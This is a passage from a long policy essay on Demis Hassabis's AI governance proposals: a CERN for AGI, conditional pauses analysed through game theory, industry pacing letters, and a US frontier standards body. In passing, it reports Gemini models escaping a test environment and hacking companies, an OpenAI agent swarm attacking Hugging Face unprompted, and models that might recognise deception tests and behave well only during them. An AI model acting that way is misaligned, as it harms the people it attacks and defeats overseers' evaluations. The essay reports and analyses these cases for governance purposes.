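But he also told the audience that the protein problem suited AI so well because it had a clear objective and a system could learn from about 150,000 structures, which biologists had spent 50 years working out by experiment. Many problems in medicine have neither a clear objective nor that kind of data. He said there should be 20 AlphaFolds and that there aren't enough such examples yet. He could reply that the laboratories would have produced more if chatbots hadn't taken up so much of their attention. That is plausible, at least for DeepMind, though nobody can check it.

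A ten-year delay also seems worse the more good one expects from AGI. Hassabis thinks that AI may help to cure all disease. If some of those cures require AGI, people would die waiting for it, and he would have to believe that the careful route reduces the risk of catastrophe enough to justify those deaths. He may well believe this, but he has said that the size of the risk is unknown.

### A laboratory, an inspectorate and a forum of states

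Early in 2025 Hassabis spoke of three bodies that would work side by side: the CERN for research, the monitor like the IAEA, and a kind of technical United Nations in which many countries would decide how to use the systems. The three would have quite different jobs, though people often conflate them because all are modelled on international organisations.

The laboratory would do the research, and the monitor would look for dangerous projects elsewhere. IAEA inspectors do this for nuclear energy by measuring nuclear material and comparing the results with what governments have declared. The largest AI training runs need very large data centres, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, mentions the possibility of detecting and inspecting these centres. Inspectors can only report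 what they find, though. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

The forum would have to decide how states vote. In the UN General Assembly each country has one vote, but most resolutions don't bind anyone. The Security Council can bind all members, but the United States, China and three other states can each veto its decisions. For AGI, the effect of a veto would depend on whether the forum had to approve every release or releases were allowed unless it voted to forbid them. China or the United States could block any release under the first rule, and could block a ban on a dangerous system under the second. Hassabis hasn't said which rule he has in mind.

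The three bodies also depend on each other. Without a monitor, the joint laboratory could spend two years on careful testing while a secret project finished first. A monitor could find the secret project, but the project's owners would want something in return for closing it, and the obvious thing to offer is a share in the joint laboratory's work. Without a forum, the laboratory's directors would decide for everyone how to use AGI, which would raise Musk's objection to DeepMind again.

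### How CERN works, and where AI differs

Twelve European states founded CERN by a treaty that came into force in 1954, and about two dozen states belong to it now. Each pays according to its national income and has one vote on the governing council. CERN builds and runs particle accelerators, but most of the scientists who use them work for universities. Under the treaty, CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and make its results generally available.

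CERN's way of checking results would suit AI. Two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors on the same collider, and in 2012 both found the Higgs boson. Similarly, two teams with no product to sell could examine the same AI system with different methods before its release.

A joint AGI laboratory would find it much harder to adopt CERN's practice of open publication. A physicist who has read all of CERN's papers still needs a 27-kilometre collider to repeat its experiments. But a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. The laboratory could publish its safety methods, but it would have to guard the weights, its most important result, even from people in its member states.

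Unlike the Higgs boson, AGI would also be useful to every army in the world. Google now sells AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. When Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised, Hassabis answered that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted any more that democratic values would win. He thought DeepMind's work on cyber defence and biosecurity was very important for the West. This position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with CERN's rule on military work. Someone who holds this position might also hesitate to give China an equal share in AGI. Politics has affected even CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

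The largest difference is that private companies already lead AI. CERN's founders couldn't individually afford the machines they wanted, and no company wanted to build them. They didn't need to forbid anyone from competing, because the cost was enough to prevent it. The United States began building a bigger collider in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, largely because of the expense. Several AI companies can already afford the machines, employ the experts and earn money from each version of their technology. Governments would have to buy these companies out, persuade them to contribute or compete with them.

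### Other plans with the same name

Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, calls a CERN-inspired coalition for AI research an increasingly prominent proposal. People who propose one often want different things from it.

In Europe the label mostly means a European institute. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from early 2025, takes up a proposal by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The institute would research how to make AI reliable, scale up promising methods into large systems, and work on applications and hardware. Programme directors with a lot of freedom would oversee outside teams, as at ARPA, the American agency that funded the early internet, while in-house teams would do the more sensitive work. EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada would have ultimate control.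 Two boards of independent experts would advise them, one on whether the institute was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling and deployment.

The institute would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, several times what CERN spends, but the blueprint notes that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The institute is meant to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the first day, and later to be able to work on the world's most advanced systems. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the same think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, called for the participating governments and businesses to share the benefits. The plan may be good for Europe, but it would add another competitor to the race that Hassabis's CERN was supposed to end.

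Ho and colleagues propose four institutions and compare one of them, the AI Safety Project, to CERN. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so that they could work on safety. They also propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and give its members access to it. It would mainly serve countries that can't build such systems themselves. For this proposal they draw on the examples of Gavi, the alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. More speculatively, the Collaborative could offer safe technology to states that accept stricter rules or limits on military AI. It could also use its own systems to repair security flaws and detect misuse.

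The other two institutions are a scientific commission like the IPCC and a governance organisation that sets standards, modelled partly on the IAEA. The paper appeared three months before Hassabis's interview with *The Guardian*. The list he gave in the interview matches three of the paper's four institutions, probably not by coincidence, since some of his own researchers had written the paper. He left out the Collaborative, the only one that might have developed frontier AI.

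Miles Brundage, who helped write that paper while at OpenAI, has since argued for a version closer to Hassabis's later one. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a "CERN for AI" that would pool the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go furthest, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a ban on everyone else, though companies could still make narrow systems for particular tasks. The paper leaves aside whether states would agree to this.

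### What Hassabis leaves open

Hassabis's remarks fit several of these designs because he hasn't settled where they differ. He speaks of "the best minds", so it isn't clear whether individuals, companies or states would join. If scientists joined as individuals, as physicists do at CERN, their employers would keep their models and could continue developing them. If states joined, the project could be backed by law, but the scientists would need their governments' permission to cooperate.

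Someone would also have to hold the weights. In 2024 Hassabis said that the world wouldn't need one AGI for everybody, and that different countries and people could have their own once researchers had found provably safe designs. During the dangerous period before then, the weights would have to be on computers in some country, and that country's government could seize them. The project could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several members, so that no member could copy or run the model alone. This would protect the weights from thieves and make a seizure less useful, but the model has to be decrypted to run, and soldiers occupying the building could wait until it was decrypted to take it.

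He hasn't said what the companies would stop doing either. Google might send 200 researchers to the project and keep training Gemini, but then the project would compete with one of its own members. If Google stopped AI development, it would give up a product that much of its business increasingly depends on. A compromise would let companies sell their existing models and improve them for particular uses, but not train more capable ones. The members would then need a way to measure "more capable", and the rankings of late 2026 give little reason to think they would agree on one.

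Somebody also has to decide when the final steps begin. Waiting for a system that meets Hassabis's strict definition of AGI could be too late, since its owner might by then have a decisive lead and little reason to share. It would be more sensible to begin when a system can do most AI research without help. But each company would run the first tests on its own models, and whichever was ahead would have the most to lose from reporting that it had reached the threshold.

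### An allied project without China

The United States and its allies could try to persuade Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the other American developers to take the final steps together. There is some interest in cooperation within this group. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports that Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a US-led coalition at the G7, the club of large rich democracies. Sharing a laboratory would take much more cooperation than agreeing on rules, but the same governments would have to do both.

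This would end the race between the American companies, and the project could use its lead over China to work on safety. The lead would have to last until that work was done. DeepMind's original plan had the same requirement, but with OpenAI as the rival instead of China.

China would also react. If rival states combined all their best laboratories to reach AGI first, China would see them much as Musk saw DeepMind, with the added threat of their armies. Chinese leaders would have good reason to spend more and hide their work, which could shorten the lead the plan depends on.

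Such a project would be no use by the standard Hassabis set at Davos, where he said the West couldn't do this alone. He could still defend it as a first stage. In ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, he calls his proposed American standards effort "a strong starting point" for international standards, though ITPro doubts that China would have a reason to follow them. Ho and colleagues note that small clubs of like-minded countries decide more easily but may find it harder to bring in others later. The allies could offer China access to safe systems in exchange for inspections. They would do better to offer this early, before China built its own AGI and no longer needed theirs.

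### A project for safety research only

The 2023 version would be the easiest to start because companies would keep their models, governments would pay, and researchers could publish most of their results, as physicists do. It would also help even if states never agreed on anything else. If joint research cut the time needed to make AGI safe from two years to six months, a careful laboratory would need a much shorter lead, and anyone asking the others to wait would be asking for a much shorter delay.

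However, the researchers would need access to the newest models, which companies guard closely. Ho and colleagues expect this to be a problem. They also doubt it is worth taking safety researchers away from the frontier laboratories, where they can work with those models and influence how their employers use them.

The project couldn't make anyone apply what it discovered, either. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the laboratories were in a prisoners' dilemma, where each side gains by being less careful whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone took care. If the project invented an excellent test that took three months to run, a company would gain three months by skipping it. Methods that took little time or money would spread quickly, but more demanding ones might not. Some safety research also improves products. Researchers who worried about safety helped develop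 the method of training AI on people's ratings of its behaviour, which later became an important part of ChatGPT.

### One project and no others

A global monopoly would deal with the prisoners' dilemma by leaving nobody to race against. Ho and colleagues mention a precedent among the models for their Collaborative, the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in 1946. It would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the system of control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first, and the plan failed. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

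A monopoly on AGI would have a similar timing problem. The leading companies and the governments behind them would keep their models until they trusted the inspections. Everyone else would have to stop work first and hope that the leaders kept their promise. States may also fear that others will cheat undetected, or that inspectors will pass secrets to their own governments.

Inspection would be possible at first because frontier training needs so much computing power, but it would get harder. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At this rate, a dangerous system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million in two years, and $10,000 after the extra ten years that Hassabis was willing to wait. The trend may well slow before then. Even so, a monopoly that begins by inspecting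 a few dozen giant data centres might eventually have to watch ordinary businesses, unless it used its time to build defences against other people's AI.

### Concentrated power, theft and delay

The obvious objection to a monopoly is that it would give a single institution more power than any government has ever had. It would resemble the singleton scenario, except that several states would govern it. Supporters can reply that someone will gain this power anyway, and that it is safer for many states to share it than for one company or president to hold it. They could also separate the laboratory from the forum that decides how AGI is used, and set the monopoly to end once others could build AGI safely. Institutions rarely choose to close themselves, so it would be more reassuring if someone outside the institution decided when that point had come.

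A joint project would also attract spies from around the world. Even close allies can't rule out espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the Manhattan Project's British team, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. A project with Chinese, American and European staff would have far more people with divided loyalties. But several companies now keep valuable model weights under commercial security, and a government might find it easier to defend one site than six. Theft would also matter less if the countries most capable of it were already members with a right to the results. This last point applies only to a global project. An allied project without China would still have to worry about theft by countries outside it.

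A treaty could also take too long. European physicists began pressing for a joint laboratory in 1949, and the treaty came into force nearly five years later. In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in two or three years. Even a faster treaty could produce a laboratory whose equipment was out of date when it opened. But the members could begin with contracts between companies and negotiate the treaty afterwards. CERN's founders had a provisional organisation at work two years before their treaty came into force. The Centre for Future Generations chose a legal form that the EU treaty already provides for, partly for speed. These shortcuts work best for small groups that trust each other, however, so they favour an allied project over a global one.

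### Why a leader would join

A company that expects to win the race gives up a lot by joining a joint project. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies are racing, that the race carries a 20 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which nobody gets anything, and that a joint project would reduce this risk to 5 per cent and split the gains equally. Each company that joins can expect 95 per cent of a third, or about 32 per cent of the prize. A company with a one-in-three chance of winning the race can expect only about 27 per cent from racing, so it should join. But a company that thinks it has an even chance of winning expects 40 per cent from racing and should refuse. With these numbers, companies will join only if they put their own chances of winning below about 40 per cent.

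Each company's opinion of itself is therefore a serious obstacle. Each of the three could believe it had an even chance, and all three would then refuse, although at least one must be wrong. In August 2026, Hassabis told his staff he firmly believed Google would lead.

The best reply is that leads have become very short, and a company that keeps falling behind might come to value a guaranteed share. The project could also give larger shares to companies that contribute more. And the calculation counts a catastrophe only as the loss of the companies' prize. Anyone who also counts the deaths of the people involved, including their own families, should be willing to join even if their odds of winning are fairly good.

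Announcing a CERN for AGI could make companies work faster, even if they all preferred the joint project. In the months before it opened, each would want to secure the best model and the strongest claim to a share. To prevent this, they would have to agree to stop or slow down before the laboratory existed.

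## A pause on condition that everyone joins

A *conditional pause* is a halt or slowdown that a developer says it would accept if all the relevant rivals did the same. Hassabis came close to promising one at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, and then described his dream of a CERN for AGI. *Hassabis on the future of AI* takes the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, and Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January.

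Chang's question already assumed that every rival company would stop. Hassabis added a condition about countries, that the whole world had to agree "at least on some kind of minimum standards". It isn't clear how much agreement this requires. China might accept a common test for biological weapons risks, for example, without slowing down, and Hassabis presumably wouldn't want Google to stop for that. If he meant that every country had to join the pause itself, any one of them could prevent it. A year earlier he had given Axios (2025) a slightly weaker condition, that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, and cited climate policy as a sign of how hard that is.

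He also didn't say how long the pause should last or what should end it. Chang had asked only about bigger models, so a company could observe such a pause and still improve its existing models with better training methods.

### Why Google wouldn't stop alone

The reasoning behind the condition goes roughly like this:

1. If one company stops alone, its rivals will reach AGI at about the same time as before, so the world is hardly any safer.
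2. If all the companies stop together, everyone gains time and nobody falls behind.
3. Researchers can use that time to make AI safer.

A company should therefore be willing to stop with the others but not by itself, and the main obstacle is getting everyone to agree.

Hassabis held a similar view in March 2023, when he declined to sign an open letter asking all laboratories to pause for six months. He thought a pause wouldn't achieve much by itself. Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too simple to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

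The first premise is plausible while rivals are only weeks or months behind. But it leaves out the harm a company's own models might do. Gemini models had reportedly escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies, and pausing to fix that would help whether or not OpenAI paused too.

The second premise is too optimistic, because a pause keeps companies in their current order in the race. That would have suited Google in January 2026, after the success of Gemini 3, but in August it would have kept the company behind four American rivals. A company that is behind has a reason to want the pause delayed until after its next model.

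### A game with two developers

As an illustration, suppose Google and one rival each have to choose between pausing and racing without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to Google, on an arbitrary scale. The rival's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Google pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Google races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

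In the case where racing against a pauser is worth 3, if the rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to Google on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better when *p* is above 2/3. So two companies that both prefer a joint pause to any other outcome will still race if each thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the other will pause.

If racing against a rival that pauses is worth 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* that pausing is worth, whatever the probability. The game is then a prisoners' dilemma, in which Google would race even if it were certain that the rival would pause.

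Hassabis's answer to Chang fits a payoff of 3, since he would pause if he knew that everyone else would. But at Stanford in May, he called the race a prisoners' dilemma, which requires a payoff like 5. Perhaps he used the term loosely, as many people do, or he may think that his rivals would exploit a pause even though he wouldn't. Companies only need good reason to trust each other if the payoff is 3, but if it is 5, someone also has to make racing less attractive. For example, a penalty worth 2 for racing while the other side pauses would reduce the payoff from 5 to 3.

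Agreement also gets harder with more companies. Suppose Google has five rivals who decide independently, and the pause fails if any one of them races. With the payoff of 3, the chance that all five pause must exceed 2/3, so each must be about 92 per cent likely to do so. If each is 90 per cent likely to pause, the chance that all five will is only 59 per cent, and Google should race.

That calculation changes if one law or treaty covers all five rivals, because their decisions are then no longer independent. If Google thought there was a 70 per cent chance that such a law would hold for everyone, it should pause. This is a good argument for involving governments, even if every chief executive means well.

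The best-known formal model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down but makes a disaster less likely if that team wins. The team with the best combination of skill and speed builds the first AI. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that the danger can rise when there are more teams and when teams mind more about losing to each other. More surprisingly, it can also rise when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much care it would have to give up to get ahead. This is an argument against publishing exact rankings of who is ahead. It is a weaker argument against inspection, because a pause requires companies to know whether their rivals have stopped,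 not how good their rivals' models are.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more recent model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which allows one of two players to be ahead. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, the prize, the harm from losing control and the doubt about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to overtake it. According to the article, making the laggard more afraid of a catastrophe ends this last case in the model, but cutting off its supply of chips doesn't. The model also leaves less room for agreement when the winner's advantage is larger, much as the simple game does when the 3 becomes a 5.

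### What a conditional promise is worth

Hassabis's answer at Davos won him a lot of praise online from people who worry about AI safety. Wright was less impressed, pointing out that it was easy to say because nobody expected all the other companies to be willing to pause any time soon. Hassabis gave up nothing by saying it, and he could keep going without breaking his word as long as any rival did too.

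One can reply that public statements sometimes help when the obstacle is doubt. In the game with a payoff of 3, both companies may race only because each underestimates the other's willingness to stop. If both said publicly that they would pause, each might put the other's chance of stopping above 2/3, and neither would need to sacrifice anything first.

But a company that secretly plans to race would make the same promise. It gets 3 if its rival pauses and only 2 if its rival races, so it benefits from sounding cooperative. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games of this kind in 1990. The others therefore learn more from a promise if the company has to give something up to make it, or if they can check whether the company is keeping it.

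Checking also makes pausing first less dangerous. A company that had paused would lose less before it started again if inspectors could catch a cheat within weeks. If this raised the lone pauser's payoff from 0 to 1, pausing would be the better choice once the rival's chance of pausing exceeded 1/2, instead of 2/3.

A conditional promise can still commit its maker to something specific. Several American states have passed laws that would give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined. The laws have no effect until then, but anyone can see what each state has promised and what would trigger it. Google could similarly name the companies that would have to join, the kind of training it would stop, and the inspectors it would accept. In 2026, it had several chances to take steps toward such a promise.

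### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They didn't call for an immediate slowdown, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

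Someone who would pause if everyone else did should want almost exactly this, and some of Google's most senior researchers signed it. They included Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder; Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer; and Anca Dragan, who leads its safety and alignment work. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July shows 191 signatories from Google, compared with 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, although Google is by far the largest of the three. Danny Sawyer, another Google signatory, thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

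John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, gave the reason for signing that best fits the game. He signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Many researchers may already have been privately worried, but after the statement they could also count on their colleagues at other companies knowing about that worry.

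*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both issued supportive statements. Meta declined to comment. Google told Bloomberg only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society", according to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms*. That statement neither endorsed nor refused the request. Google may have felt that it had already made its position clear, because two weeks earlier Hassabis had published a proposal for a standards body with the power to coordinate a slowdown, as Semafor noted. But the company could easily have backed a request for tools that its own chief executive's position required.

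### Amodei's essay and Hassabis's reply

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he made clear that he didn't want to halt training.

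His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Only Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators was unconditional.

Most of the actual slowing down therefore still depended on others, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out. The reasons are legal as well as competitive. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption. Bloomberg, cited in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, said it was unclear whether the authorities would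 allow coordinated pacing. Even if every chief executive said yes to Chang's question, the law might therefore stop them from acting on it.

Hassabis answered on X the next day. He wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", that the details needed working through, and that this was why he had proposed a standards body. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* gives the full reply. Altman also agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote that Amodei was right but didn't specify what he was right about. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not backed the essay by then, though Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the employees' letter.

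Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compares the four replies and notes that Hassabis, unlike Altman, didn't commit his laboratory to admitting outside evaluators. He preferred an outside body under federal supervision to evaluators the company hires itself. This is reasonable because a company can end a contract more easily than it can get rid of a regulator. But the body didn't exist yet, and Google could have admitted evaluators in the meantime.

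### Who let the evaluators in

Anthropic carried out its promise on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish its findings without approval, with narrow exceptions such as customer data. If Anthropic asks METR to remove something, METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the request was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

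OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman had pledged. Access depends on what each study needs. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

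Google had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, together with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories agreed to independent evaluations, but the accord is voluntary. By early December, Google didn't appear to have announced anything as extensive as Anthropic's arrangement with METR, or even OpenAI's more limited one. It may have given outside experts more access than it has made public. But private access would do little to support a joint pause, because the other companies need to see that Google is complying.

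Evaluators inside a company are especially important because outsiders can't easily see whether it has slowed down. The New Indian Express compares this problem with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions. METR's staff can tell the difference at Anthropic, but the Chinese government seems very unlikely to give them the same access to Alibaba or DeepSeek.

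### Washington and Beijing

Hassabis's condition can be met only if the American and Chinese governments agree, since they oversee nearly all the leading developers, and neither welcomed Amodei's plan. Within three days of the essay, Donald Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". He also said that whoever wins AI wins. If he believes this literally, he values being first too highly for almost any joint pause to appeal to him. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China and protect an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

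The Chinese reaction was more than propaganda. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop its companies from copying American models, so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. From Beijing, this looks like an offer to slow down together after the United States has secured its lead. Amodei could answer that no American government would agree to slow down without these measures, and he is probably right, but China still has little reason to join.

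The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to launch a dialogue on it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their summit in Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to the Chinese account reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

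Even the channel needs groundwork. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. In the terms of the game, China would be pausing just when it hoped to do so.

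Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying on 10 November that the US and China also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that the dialogue was due to continue around a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

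Shared testing methods could become the "minimum standards" that Hassabis mentioned at Davos. A warning channel would give officials on both sides practice in telling each other about failures, which they would need for any larger agreement. The plans announced before Shenzhen didn't include a limit on how fast either country develops AI, but they would make a joint pause easier to arrange if both governments later wanted one.

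### Anthropic slows down a little

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it got better at spotting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, reports that he called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

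Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waiting periods would add up to only 12 weeks.

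These steps are small, but Anthropic took them without waiting for others. Its recent lead probably made that easier. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The releases didn't break any promise, because Hassabis had only spoken of pausing if everyone did, and a six-week delay by one competitor is far from meeting that condition.

Anthropic's position also makes Hassabis's condition harder to meet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. So the chief executive who has done most to slow his own company down wouldn't currently agree to the pause Chang described. Amodei and Hassabis might agree more easily on a speed limit for all the American companies, but that wouldn't meet the standard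 Hassabis set at Davos unless China joined too.

Hassabis was also still running DeepMind when he told Chang "I think so". Since the August reorganisation, the decision to join a pause would fall to Pichai.

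## A standards body for frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis asks the United States to create a Frontier AI Standards Body. Its everyday work would be testing new models before their release, but it could also organise a slowdown. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee it.

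The idea had become topical in June, when an export-control order from Washington froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no rules or procedure to go by. OpenAI wanted to avoid the same treatment, so at first it offered GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of the other laboratories on his plan, and in February he had called for "smart regulation" at a summit in Delhi, according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). The June order mainly gave the other companies a selfish reason to listen, since a predictable review is easier to plan for than a sudden ban.

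### How a model would get through

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would be "frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". The procedure would then go like this:

1. The laboratory shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
2. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help where national security is involved.
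3. Further tests, for models that act as agents, look for deception and for attempts to get around safety guardrails.
4. After the release, the laboratory and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities that turn up.

All of this would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, the law would require frontier models to pass them before being deployed in the American market. Hassabis thinks this requirement "could quickly follow".

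The body would also encourage good practices such as publishing technical details, vetting key staff and spending enough on safety research. Among other things, it would check whether a model reasons in text that people can read. Today's models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, and examiners can search these steps for signs of deception. Examiners would lose this evidence if a developer switched to a model that reasoned in long strings of numbers.

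Hassabis wants the body to update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and to replace any that have become too easy. The labs would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own "held-out" tests, which the labs would never see. A company that knows the questions can train its model on them, even by accident, and the score is then a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. This is especially serious in tests for deception, because a model might learn to recognise the test and behave well only during it.

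Hassabis doesn't explain what would count as a pass. For deception this seems fairly simple, since less is better. But a model that is good at finding security flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. If the body failed every such model, it would stop nearly all progress at the frontier, and if it passed every one with reasonable safeguards, a great deal would depend on those safeguards. Google took a middle course with Gemini 4 Argon, giving it to selected cybersecurity defenders two weeks before everyone else. The body would probably need the power to approve limited releases like this, and someone would have to decide whom to trust with them.

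Thirty days is also not very long. Google introduced Argon on 30 September and its successor, Carbon, on 29 October. If Google had shared each model 30 days ahead, the testers would have received Carbon the day before Argon came out, while also testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. This is partly why Hassabis says the body would need substantial funding to pay for computing power and attract very good researchers.

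### A threshold that moves

Earlier American and European schemes decided which models needed oversight by the computing power used to train them. This is a rough guide, because developers keep getting more out of the same computers. Hassabis's benchmarks instead measure what people worry about. They also let him exempt start-ups' and universities' models that fall below the thresholds, without a special rule for open-source developers. He is proud of how "elegant" this is, according to his interview with *The Economist*, which the *Hindustan Times* reprinted in full as *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*.

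However, a company knows before training starts how much computing power it will use, while benchmarks can be run only once there is a model to test. Benchmarks would be enough for a body that inspects finished products, but one that might have to slow down development would also need advance notice of large training runs.

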